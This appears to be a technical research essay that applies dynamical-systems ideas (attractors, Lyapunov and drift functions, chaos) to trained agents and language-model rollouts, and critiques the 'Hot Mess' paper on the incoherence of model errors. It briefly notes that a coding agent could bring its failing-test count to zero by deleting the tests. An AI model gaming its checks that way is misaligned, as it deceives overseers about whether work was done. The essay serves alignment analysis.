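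The share of trajectories that are chaotic reportedly rises from between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 in three dimensions to nearly all in about 50 dimensions. Two hundred runs are too few to measure a share as small as 1 in 10,000, so the three-dimensional figure is less certain than the 50-dimensional one. From about 15 dimensions upward, most of the chaotic trajectories wander through nearly the whole available region, so they do not stay near any small target.

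Ispolatov's group explains the trend by estimating how often an equilibrium is stable. For the simplest systems, each eigenvalue at an equilibrium has a negative real part with probability of about 0.85. If the eigenvalues were independent, an equilibrium would be stable 61% of the time in three dimensions but only about 0.03% of the time in 50. The group acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption, but the resulting curve fits their simulations reasonably well.

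Albers, Sprott and Crutchfield (2006), in *Persistent Chaos in High Dimensions*, surveyed systems that move in steps, using small neural networks with random weights. Each network computes the next number in a sequence from the previous d numbers. A scale factor s multiplies the weights inside the network. When s is very small, the network is nearly linear and settles to a fixed point or a cycle. When s is very large, its units act like on-off switches and the sequence repeats. Chaos dominates at intermediate values of s. More than 99% of the 15,800 networks with over 32 units and 32 dimensions followed this pattern. The number of positive Lyapunov exponents peaked at about d/4.

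The group also fixed s at 3, drew 700 networks for each dimension, and made 100 small random changes to the weights of each. The probability of finding periodic behavior fell roughly as 1/d², so doubling the dimension divided it by about four. This decline is far slower than e^(−0.27d²).

These studies make a good case that well-behaved systems are rare among large random ones when strong interactions connect all the variables and nothing holds the system to a target. This seems to be the sound part of the intuition behind the measure-zero claim. But how quickly they become rare varies enormously with how the systems are drawn, and they are no longer rare when the pull toward the target is strong enough.

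### Who draws the systems at random?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM answers the measure-zero claim with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the passage, optimizers do have measure zero, but so do systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic. By the same argument, we would expect language models to be unable to write coherent text. Developers do not draw models at random from all dynamical systems, so that set is the wrong reference class for estimating how likely a model is to be an optimizer.

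Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude's response was correct and was the point he was making. He said that almost every interesting property someone might want in a dynamical system has measure zero, and that developers usually have to work hard to get it.

Strictly speaking, both sides are wrong to accept "measure zero". A network that always picks the word with the highest score keeps producing the same text after a small enough change to its weights, unless two scores are exactly tied. Writing a grammatical page is therefore an inequality property, like lowering a loss outside a small ball, and it has positive measure among networks of a given design. Replacing "measure zero" with "extremely rare" fixes the error without changing the argument much.

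The two sides also agree on more than the exchange suggests. RobertM allows that the weaker claim, that coherent optimizers take considerable effort to build, may be trivially true, and adds that the leading AI companies are making that effort. The two sides still disagree about how much effort it takes and whether it takes more than other properties that developers have already managed to train, neither of which can be determined from the measure of a set.

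Goal-seeking systems can be rare among random linear systems and still be easy to reach by training. Suppose we train A by gradient descent to lower the growth rate of |z|², averaged over all states at distance 1 from the origin. This average equals 2/d times the sum of the diagonal entries of A, so every training step lowers each diagonal entry of A and every eigenvalue of S by the same amount.

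In ten dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of S typically starts near 3.9. If each step lowers every diagonal entry by 0.1, all the eigenvalues are negative after about 40 steps. In a hundred dimensions this takes about 140 steps, although the probability that a random draw has only negative eigenvalues is about 10^−1210. The number of steps grows roughly as √d, while that probability falls faster than exponentially.

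Training is especially easy in this example because the goal is known, the gradient is available, and one simple change fixes every direction at once. The example proves that rare systems aren't necessarily hard to find by training, but it doesn't show that training a network to pursue a goal is easy.

### What training produced on a small grid

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, examined trained systems small enough to map completely. An agent moves one square at a time on a grid, usually 8 by 8, and has to reach whichever square is set as its goal. It is rewarded only when it arrives. Over 500 practice episodes, a small neural network learns to estimate how promising each square is for each goal. After training, the agent always makes the move it rates highest.

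For a given goal, every square then has exactly one successor. Drawing an arrow from each square to its successor gives a functional graph. Since the number of squares is finite, every path eventually returns to a square it has already visited, then repeats the same loop forever. Each loop is an attractor. One of them is the goal, where the agent stops. The others are single squares where the agent gets stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into a wall, and cycles of two or more squares.

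We can compare the trained agents with random ones. If the agent chose a fixed move for each square by rolling a four-sided die, on average fewer than four of the other 63 squares would lead to a given goal, or about 6%. The probability that all 63 would lead there is about one in 700 billion. (Every such arrangement corresponds to one spanning tree of the grid, a network of paths that joins all the squares without any loops, and there are about 1.3 × 10^26 of these among 4^63 possible sets of moves.)

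With the better of two learning rules, trained agents reached the goal within 16 moves from an average of 44% of starts. For some goals, every square led to the goal. Dash shows one such example, with the goal near the center of the grid. So a modest amount of training produced an arrangement that would almost never arise by random choice.

The same training also produced many failures. Dash trained 20 agents in each of five settings, including a 12-by-12 grid and a grid with walls and a narrow passage, and classified the resulting 7,760 graphs, one for each pair of agent and goal.

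| Type of graph | Share of graphs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of squares lead to the goal | 17.4% | 94% |
| One wrong attractor captures at least half the squares, and more than the goal | 54.1% | 7% |
| Several attractors divide the squares | 24.5% | 24% |
| Other contested cases | 4.0% | 55% |

So in more than half the graphs, most starting squares led to the same wrong place. Results could differ completely between neighboring goals. One trained agent reached one goal from every starting square, but when the goal was diagonally next to that one, most squares led into a cycle. Changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the practice episodes, produced agents whose average success on the open 8-by-8 grid ranged from 26% to 67%.

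Dash also found a sign of failure that takes little computation to check. An agent can enter the goal only from a neighboring square, so if none of the neighbors leads into it, no other start can succeed. On the open 8-by-8 grid with the better rule, Dash predicted failure whenever at most half the neighbors led in. This test identified 93% of the goals that agents reached from fewer than a quarter of starts, and 92% of its predictions of failure were correct. For some goals, every neighbor led in but much of the grid still led to other attractors, so success near a goal did not guarantee a large basin.

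These networks are small and had very little training, and more training might remove many of the wrong attractors. The study also doesn't test the effect of dimension, because a 12-by-12 grid has more states than an 8-by-8 one but is still two-dimensional. The share of goals with at most half of their neighboring squares leading into them rose from 53% on the smaller grid to 75% on the larger one, but agents on the larger grid had the same 500 episodes to learn more than twice as many squares.

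All these agents count as optimizers, including the ones stuck against a wall, if the observer may choose the target and the measure of progress after training. If the target is instead the goal that Dash specified, about one graph in six comes close.

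## What kind of dynamical system is a language model rollout?

A rollout is one complete run of a language model, in which the model reads its own outputs, and any tool results, before producing more. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a language model as three systems that operate on different timescales. Training changes the model's weights, one optimizer step at a time. The forward pass uses the model's layers to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Generation, which produces the rollout, repeats the forward pass to add one token at a time while the weights stay fixed.

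The theorems about gradient descent apply to training, not to rollouts, because a rollout is generation. A model trained by an optimizer need not act as an optimizer when it runs.

Let s be the context, meaning all the text so far. The model gives every possible next token y a score z(y), called a logit, and then picks a token at random with

probability of y = e^(z(y)/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

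The temperature T controls the randomness. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Appending the chosen token to s gives the next context. Farid points out that generation is a Markov chain on a growing space of contexts, since the probabilities depend only on the present context. If the model uses tools, the state must also include anything else that affects their outputs, such as the files on a computer.

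### A state that never recurs

The context grows at every step of a rollout, so a rollout cannot cycle back to an earlier context, and its only equilibria are finished texts. Once two rollouts differ in a token, they can never reach the same context again, so they cannot fully converge. The negative of the context's length decreases at every step for any model on any task, just as the negative of the date does for a clock that shows the full date.

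Interesting claims about rollouts therefore concern some summary of the context, such as the last 50 tokens, the current draft of an essay or the state of a code base. A summary can return to an old value, so it can have equilibria and cycles. But it usually doesn't determine what happens next. For example, two programs can both fail 12 tests even though one needs a single correction and the other needs a complete rewrite.

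Some models read only a fixed number of recent tokens, so the summary is exact for them. *n*-gram models, which predict each token from the previous n − 1, are the simplest case. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes each step of such a model as appending a token and dropping the oldest, which gives a Markov chain on a finite set of contexts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats large language models with a fixed window the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible contexts.

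A finite chain has a unique stationary distribution if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no fixed period. This distribution gives the share of time the chain spends in each context in the long run. At any temperature above zero, the formula above gives every token some chance, so both conditions hold. The stationary distribution does not depend on the starting context, so in the long run the prompt, including any task in it, has no effect on the chain. When a model is working on a task, the interesting behavior happens while the prompt still has an effect.

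The dimension of a rollout is also ambiguous. Specifying the context takes one number per token, so by this count the dimension grows during the run. This count doesn't depend on the model's size, because two models with the same vocabulary have the same possible contexts even if one is a thousand times larger. One can instead count the numbers in the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes for each token. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied a model with 1,536 such numbers per token and estimated that its trajectories stayed near a set whose dimension was orders of magnitude lower, though their exact estimates depended on how they measured distance. Anyone who says that a language model's behavior gets harder to constrain as its dimension grows has to specify which dimension they mean.

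### Progress on average

For a random system, it is usually too much to ask that V fall at every step. The drift condition requires only that V fall on average by at least some fixed amount c per step, whatever has happened so far, until the system reaches its goal. If V is never negative and is zero at the goal, then

expected number of steps to the goal ≤ V(0)/c

where V(0) is the starting value. The proof in Lengler (2017), in *Drift Analysis*, takes only a few lines. Let p_t be the probability that the system has not reached the goal after t steps. The next step lowers the average of V by at least c·p_t. V starts at V(0) and cannot go below zero, so c(p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + ...) is at most V(0). The sum in brackets is the expected number of steps.

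Suppose a coding agent starts with 12 failing tests. At each step, it fixes one test with probability 0.5, breaks one with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves the number unchanged. The number of failing tests falls by 0.3 per step on average, so the expected time to fix them all is at most 12/0.3 = 40 steps. Lengler also proves a matching lower bound, so the expected time is exactly 40 steps when the drift is exactly 0.3. The standard deviation is about 16 steps. The agent doesn't meet the criterion of steady progress, because one step in five breaks a test on average, but it still finishes with probability 1.

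Mathematicians have rediscovered this theorem many times. Lengler notes that in stability theory it belongs to the Lyapunov function method. The version in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) suits rollouts because it requires neither a finite state space nor that V determine what happens next. It therefore applies even if the context grows forever, as long as V keeps falling on average.

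However, V must not go below zero. In an example adapted from Kötzing, a score starts at 1 and at each step either stays there, with probability 0.99, or drops to −99. It falls by 1 per step on average, which suggests that it should reach zero in one step, but it takes 100 steps on average to drop below zero.

The average fall must also be large enough at every stage. If our agent cannot fix the last test, the drift at that stage is zero or negative, and good progress on the other 11 does not help. More often, progress slows as the easy problems run out. If the number of failing tests falls on average by 5% of its current value at each step, the drift is 0.6 with 12 failing tests but only 0.05 with one. Using the smallest drift everywhere limits the expected time to 240 steps. Kötzing gives a better theorem for this case, which lowers the limit to (1 + ln 12)/0.05, or about 70 steps.

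*AI Harness* (2026) applies the drift condition to a language model together with its harness, the software that connects it to tools. The combined system will keep operating and finish in finite expected time if it stays within its limits and some V has positive drift. The paper adds that anyone applying this result must justify the choice of V and measure or justify its drift for the particular model and harness. Even the number of failing tests is a questionable choice of V, because an agent could reduce it to zero by deleting the tests.

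### Success probability has no drift

The probability that a rollout will eventually succeed looks like a natural measure of progress. Call this probability h(s) when the context is s. It is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to choose that token:

h(s) = sum over tokens y of (probability of y) × h(s followed by y)

The right-hand side is also the expected value of h after one step, so h has no drift. For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, and its next token is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%, so the average after the step is still 60%. By the end of the rollout, h is either 0% or 100%, but its average over many rollouts is 60% at every stage.

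This is true of every model, whether it reasons carefully or guesses at random, as long as the probability is defined for the model's own way of choosing tokens. So a flat average is not evidence that the model lacks direction. Someone who could calculate h could make it rise by always choosing the token that leads to the highest h, but that would be a different policy, and its own success probability would also have no drift.

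The expected remaining time r(s) behaves differently. If the goal is certain to be reached in finite expected time, one step uses up one unit of that time, so

r(s) = 1 + (expected value of r after the next step)

and r falls by exactly one per step on average. Every such system therefore meets the drift condition with V = r and c = 1. This includes a person who wanders at random through a finite maze until they find the exit. Like a Lyapunov function that we choose after the fact, r shows very little about whether the system has a sense of direction. The difference between the wanderer and someone with a map is in how large r is at the start.

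The drift condition is also too strong for most real tasks, because it implies that the system succeeds with probability 1. If a model solves a problem in 90% of rollouts and gives a wrong final answer in the rest, the expected time to success is infinite, and no V can meet the condition. If we counted any final answer as the goal, the drift would show only that the model finishes.

### Repetition loops

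A repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over, is the clearest example of an attractor in recent tokens. The attractor is only approximate at temperatures above zero, because the model always has some chance of choosing a different token. Farid measured how hard these loops are to escape.

Farid ran two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with greedy decoding on 40 prompts for 320 tokens each. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, with a median length of 23 tokens for GPT-2 and 22 for Pythia. When the model samples at temperature T instead, its chance of staying in the loop at each step is

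1 / (1 + sum of e^(−Δ/T) over all other tokens)

where Δ is the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and that of the other token. The smallest gap in the loop acts like the height of a barrier, and at low temperature it largely determines the chance of escape.

The barrier grows as the loop repeats. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If the model has only one alternative token and T = 0.5, its chance of leaving the loop at that step is 33% in the second cycle and 0.07% in the twentieth. The recent tokens are the same in each cycle, but the context contains more copies of the phrase, which raises the probability the model assigns to continuing it.

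In most of the loops, the barrier leveled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia. A loop could last forever even with random sampling if the barrier kept growing at a steady rate, but Farid proves that a model whose logits settle eventually escapes with probability 1. At low temperature, escape may take far longer than any real run. A GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

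Raising the temperature only partly fixes looping. At T = 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's sampled texts ended in a loop. At T = 0.9 none did, but most of the text was incoherent. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82%, at T = 0.8. Farid also tried raising the temperature only after detecting a loop. This cut looping at T = 0.3 from 68% of texts to 6%, but 94% of the outputs were still repetitive because the earlier repetitions remained in the context.

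GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are tiny by current standards. Farid tested a more recent but also small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 18 school math problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. It solved 61% at T = 0.6 but only 28% at T = 0.2. None of its runs looped exactly, but at the lower temperature it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 runs reached the limit. A summary based on exact tokens would miss this kind of recurrence.

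### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system that can return to an earlier state because each round starts with only the latest version of a text. They asked eight models to paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. In further tests, most of the models also paraphrased longer passages or Chinese text. The texts tended to alternate between two similar groups of versions, even though a sentence can be rephrased in many ways.

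To measure this, the group calculated the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, as a share of the text's length, and subtracted it from 1. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. The texts resembled those from two rounds earlier but didn't always match them.

The pattern persisted when the group switched randomly among four prompts or alternated among four models. Raising the temperature made successive texts differ more, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

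At each round, the group generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which probably made cycles more likely. When they kept a random candidate instead, the cycles weakened. Their results therefore apply more to a model that strongly favors its most likely outputs than to one that samples freely.

When Wang and colleagues gave the model the previous text as well as the current one and required a version that differed from both, it settled into a cycle of three. Whether a system has an equilibrium, a cycle of two or a cycle of three can therefore depend on how much history its state includes. As with the thermostat, such a cycle rules out a strict Lyapunov function only if the target is a single state in the cycle.

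### Small differences and sudden jumps

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and compared the resulting rollouts. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause any differences.

In about 90% of pairs, the two rollouts at first produced the same tokens. The difference between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then this small difference changed which token had the highest score. The two rollouts now had different contexts, and their hidden states quickly moved far apart.

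Discrete tokens make a Lyapunov exponent hard to define for a rollout. The exponent is the rate at which a small gap between trajectories grows, but two different texts must differ by at least one whole token. The distance between rollouts stays near zero and then jumps, so an exponential curve fits it poorly, and the estimated rate depends heavily on which part of the run one uses. Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate and instead record how many tokens pass before two rollouts first differ. Farid lists the exponent for generation as unmeasured.

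The group also limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the rollouts never separated. They separated almost at once with very short windows and after a delay with very long ones, but at some lengths in between they did not separate. At those lengths, the model produced the same tokens until the altered prompt was outside the window, and from then on the two rollouts were identical. With a fixed window, the effect of a disturbance can therefore disappear completely, which is a stronger recovery than the one contraction guarantees.

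Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signs of chaos. The evidence for sensitivity is good, but two rollouts with different wording can still reach the same answer, so distances between hidden states do not show how much final answers vary between runs.

### Chaos when the output is continuous

The jumps disappear if the model never commits to a token. In Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, the model instead receives a weighted average of the embeddings of all tokens, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token. The weights are the token probabilities. Everything else in the input stays fixed, so the rule is a smooth map

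x_next = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

Here x is a list of 896 numbers in the smallest model, the rows of E are the token embeddings, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This map has ordinary Lyapunov exponents. Jones examined 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from three main families. In all three, changing the temperature or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state moved the system between repeating cycles and chaos with positive exponents.

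Chaotic runs were harder to reproduce than periodic ones. Jones ran the smallest model twice from the same start, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

Jones also removed the transformer from the formula, leaving only the step that converts x into token probabilities and averages the embeddings. The result is the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, which lowers an energy at every step and therefore cannot cycle. Adding the transformer back removes this guarantee and makes cycles and chaos possible. For some settings, Jones proved with rigorous computer arithmetic that the full model has an attracting cycle of eight states. This shows that an attractor can be certified in a system with 896 dimensions, although the proof covers only behavior near one cycle,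 not a large basin.

These results do not carry over directly to ordinary rollouts because, as Jones notes, sampled generation with a growing context is a different system. But the results do show that the transformer itself does not force its outputs to settle.

### A potential fitted to a model's choices

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* that language models do move downhill on a hidden landscape. They tested agents whose state is a single word or formula. The model reads the current state and produces the next one, so states can recur.

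They looked for detailed balance, the property of a reversible Markov chain that in the long run it moves from any state f to any state g as often as it moves back. If P(g|f) is the probability of moving from f to g, detailed balance implies that there is a potential V with

ln[P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

For example, if an agent moves from A to B with probability 0.74 and from B to A with probability 0.10, V is 2 units higher at A. These differences add up to zero around any closed loop of states, so the agent cannot be more likely to go around the loop in one direction than the other. To estimate V, Song and colleagues chose the values that minimize the sum of P(g|f)e^(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2) over all observed moves from f to g, which heavily penalizes likely moves that raise V.

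In one task, the model received a word whose letters add up to 100, with A = 1 and Z = 26, and had to produce another such word. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. GPT-5 Nano's attempts included 140 sets of three words with moves in both directions between every pair. The sums around these loops were consistent with zero, given the sampling error.

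The largest test used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. Several language models proposed the formulas, and the group recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. For pairs of formulas with transitions in both directions, the correlation r between the two sides of the equation was 0.92.

Because V comes from the same data, some correlation would appear even without detailed balance. The group therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with each move redirected to a random state and once with simulated moves that obey detailed balance exactly. They also tested agents whose states were random strings.

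| Task | Pairs | Measured r | Random moves | Exact balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words that add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Words with a sum divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Five-letter words that start with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
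| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The evidence for approximate detailed balance is strong in the formula task, fairly good in the main word task, and weaker elsewhere. One task has only 7 pairs and another has only 15, and the result for five-letter words is not far above the result for random strings. The correlation also leaves out 18,935 pairs of formulas for which the group saw moves in only one direction. The group reports that most of these pairs satisfy a weaker inequality that detailed balance implies.

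The group then found an explicit expression for V in the formula task, with 49 parameters and based on features such as a formula's complexity. Among the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.6% lowered this V, 25.8% raised it and 4.6% left it unchanged. Song and colleagues say that V would be a Lyapunov function if no possible transition raised it, so this V is not one, although it tends to fall.

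Detailed balance also doesn't imply lasting progress. In the long run, a system with detailed balance makes every move as often as its reverse, so V rises as often as it falls. The agent that moves between A and B spends most of its time at B, but it moves up to A as often as it moves back down. The 69.6% figure is compatible with this because it apparently counts each distinct transition once, however often the agent makes it. An agent that starts at a high V can still move downward for a while before it reaches this balance.

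A low potential V also doesn't mean that the agent is doing well at its task. For GPT-5 Nano's words, the fitted V closely matched minus the logarithm of how often the chain visits each word in the long run, with a correlation of 0.97 between averages over groups of words. A low V therefore mostly means that the model tends to write that word. All the valid words are equally correct, so V cannot measure progress toward a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest-potential word was "attitude", and 98% of its attempts from there failed because it either repeated the word or wrote a new one whose letters did not add up to 100.

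In the formula task, the goal is to fit the data closely, but Song and colleagues point out that formulas with a low potential don't necessarily fit better. They suggest that V reflects the models' preferences, which can differ from what the data support. Showing that the agent makes progress on the task would require choosing the fitting error as V in advance, then showing that a step from any formula that doesn't yet fit well enough reduces this error on average.

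## Do longer rollouts and larger models make less consistent errors?

Hägele and colleagues chose their targets in advance, as a test of goal pursuit requires. The targets included the correct option in a multiple-choice exam, passing a set of software tests, and the lowest point of a known function. The group ran each model many times on the same question and checked whether its errors were consistent. They expected that a model pursuing a wrong goal should repeat the same error, while the errors of a "hot mess" should vary from run to run.

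### How the measure works

The measure splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For a numerical answer, the bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the target. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the target is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its answers average 10, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 9.99 and 10.01 also scores 1, because the measure does not depend on the size of the error.

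If a model passes a software test in a share p of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. For a task with several tests, suppose we pick one of the model's failures at random and run the model again. Error-incoherence is the chance that the new run passes the test that the old one failed.

The language models in these experiments date from summer 2025 or earlier. The main ones were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 5,700 exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU). They answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt. In the main results, the Anthropic and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option instead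 of choosing one.

The models also attempted 500 repair tasks from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), 30 times each, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per attempt. They answered a further set of questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

### Longer rollouts

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. Accuracy was also lower on these questions. But on a single software test, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence, so lower accuracy does not by itself explain the rise.

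But long questions also differ from short ones in other ways. Hägele's group assumed that the answer keys contain no mistakes. If a key is wrong and the model answers correctly every time, the measure counts those answers as pure bias. Wrong keys on easy questions would therefore make the errors in short rollouts look more consistent than they are.

To control for difficulty, the group split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. On the science questions, the two halves were almost equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The software tasks showed a similar pattern.

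A second critic on LessWrong, writing after RobertM, was not convinced by this control. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. The longer half would then contain more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. This explanation and the idea that models become less coherent as they reason fit the data equally well.

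The experiments with reasoning budgets, which are settings for how much a model should think, give some support to this doubt. Raising the budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but note that the effect is much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long samples.

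*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of how models' own values influence their estimates. Longer reasoning was correlated with less bias in most of the models tested. But a model's first estimate seemed to affect both the length of its reasoning and the final bias, so the correlation was poor evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias. Reasoning also does not necessarily remove systematic error. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same four families on 30 items that test for cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased, and the small differences between the groups were within sampling error.

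Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence more reliably. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples from o4-mini for each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. With groups of size E, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each make up half of the error, averaging 32 answers lowers the variance's share from 50% to 3%. They note that this is often impractical for an agent, because it can't undo an action in the world and try again.

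### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the exam questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group, because variance fell more slowly with size than bias did there. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest exam questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

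In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the first published version of the paper emphasized the exceptions, even though error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most experiments. RobertM also considers the ratio uninteresting, because a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly "coherent", while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly "incoherent", which is no reason to feel safe from it.

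A member of Hägele's group replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The group then revised the blog post to refer to the incoherence of errors and to describe the relationship between this incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for their writing the post hastily, but defended the ratio. Companies already work hard to lower the total error, and the ratio is meant to show what kind of error remains.

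Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the group's raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more specific problem. When each sample is a single letter, error-incoherence over a whole exam is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer to that question, divided by the number that are wrong. If a model gets a question right in eight of nine samples, its one wrong answer counts entirely as variance, and it scores 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight samples and the right answer in one scores 0.125, although it is just as consistent.

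As a result, the ratio can rise when a model becomes more consistent. Consider two imaginary models that answer ten questions 30 times each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always wrong, with the same answer | 4 | 1 |
| Questions usually right | 6 (25 of 30 samples each) | 9 (28 of 30 samples each) |
| Wrong answers in total | 150 | 48 |
| Departures from the usual answer | 30 | 18 |
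| Error-incoherence | 20% | 38% |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is almost twice as high because it makes far fewer consistent errors.

This seems to have happened in the real data too. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the exam questions, including how often two samples disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, as they did on the science questions. So the larger models contradicted themselves less. A larger share of their remaining errors may still have been occasional lapses, which is all the ratio measures. But people who hear that larger models are "more incoherent" will probably expect them to contradict themselves more.

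### A transformer that imitates an optimizer

In the experiment closest to control theory, Hägele's group trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to imitate an optimizer. The loss was a quadratic bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The minimum is at b, and the matrix A makes the bowl 50 times as curved in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. At every step, the optimizer moved exactly 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent, however steep the slope was.

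The group recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's trajectories from random starts, each 4,096 steps long, and kept a tenth for validation. They wrote every number as a sign, an exponent and a few digits. The runs used four decimals, but with two, 0.5 is 5.00 × 10⁻¹ and becomes "+1500". Transformers with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters then learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, one token at a time.

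Each model started from 4,096 positions and took 2,048 steps from each. The model predicted a step, a program added it to the position, and the model received the new position as its next input. The group then measured how far the final points were from the minimum, using the geometry defined by A.

Larger models followed the true path for longer. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Error-incoherence rose during the rollouts for every model, but the smaller models eventually stalled, which reduced their variance and left them with lower error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

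The experiment cannot test their claim that the number of constraints grows exponentially with dimension, because the bowl had four dimensions throughout. Each prediction depended only on the current position, so the state of a rollout was four numbers regardless of the transformer's size.

The models always chose the most likely token, so two rollouts from the same start would be identical. Unusually, then, all the variance comes from differences between starts, and it measures how far the trajectories are from converging on a single point. If they all contracted to the same wrong point, the error would be entirely bias.

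The original optimizer doesn't make runs agree either. In one dimension, two runs that start at distances of 1 and 2 on the same side of the minimum stay exactly 1 apart for 200 steps, until the closer one reaches the minimum. That run then overshoots. For example, a step of 0.005 from 0.003 on one side of the minimum ends 0.002 past it, and the next step leads back. In four dimensions, the optimizer also ends up stepping back and forth across the minimum, along the direction of greatest curvature.

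A perfect imitator would do the same, so the fixed step length limits how small the error can get. Nearly all of that error would be variance. If half the runs end on each side of the minimum, at equal distances, their average is right and error-incoherence is 100%. With a 60:40 split at the same distances, it is still 96%. As imitation improves, the bias can therefore keep shrinking toward zero, but the fixed step length prevents the variance from doing so.

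This could explain part of the difference between the two curves. How much it explains depends on how close the larger models came to the floor. We could find out by computing the bias and variance of the original optimizer from the same starts. Ordinary gradient descent would also be a better optimizer to imitate, because its steps shrink with the slope and its runs contract to the minimum.

RobertM raises a different objection, that bias from a lack of ability is not the same as bias from a propensity to do something else. The small models got stuck on the way to the right goal rather than heading for another one. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the distinction is unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

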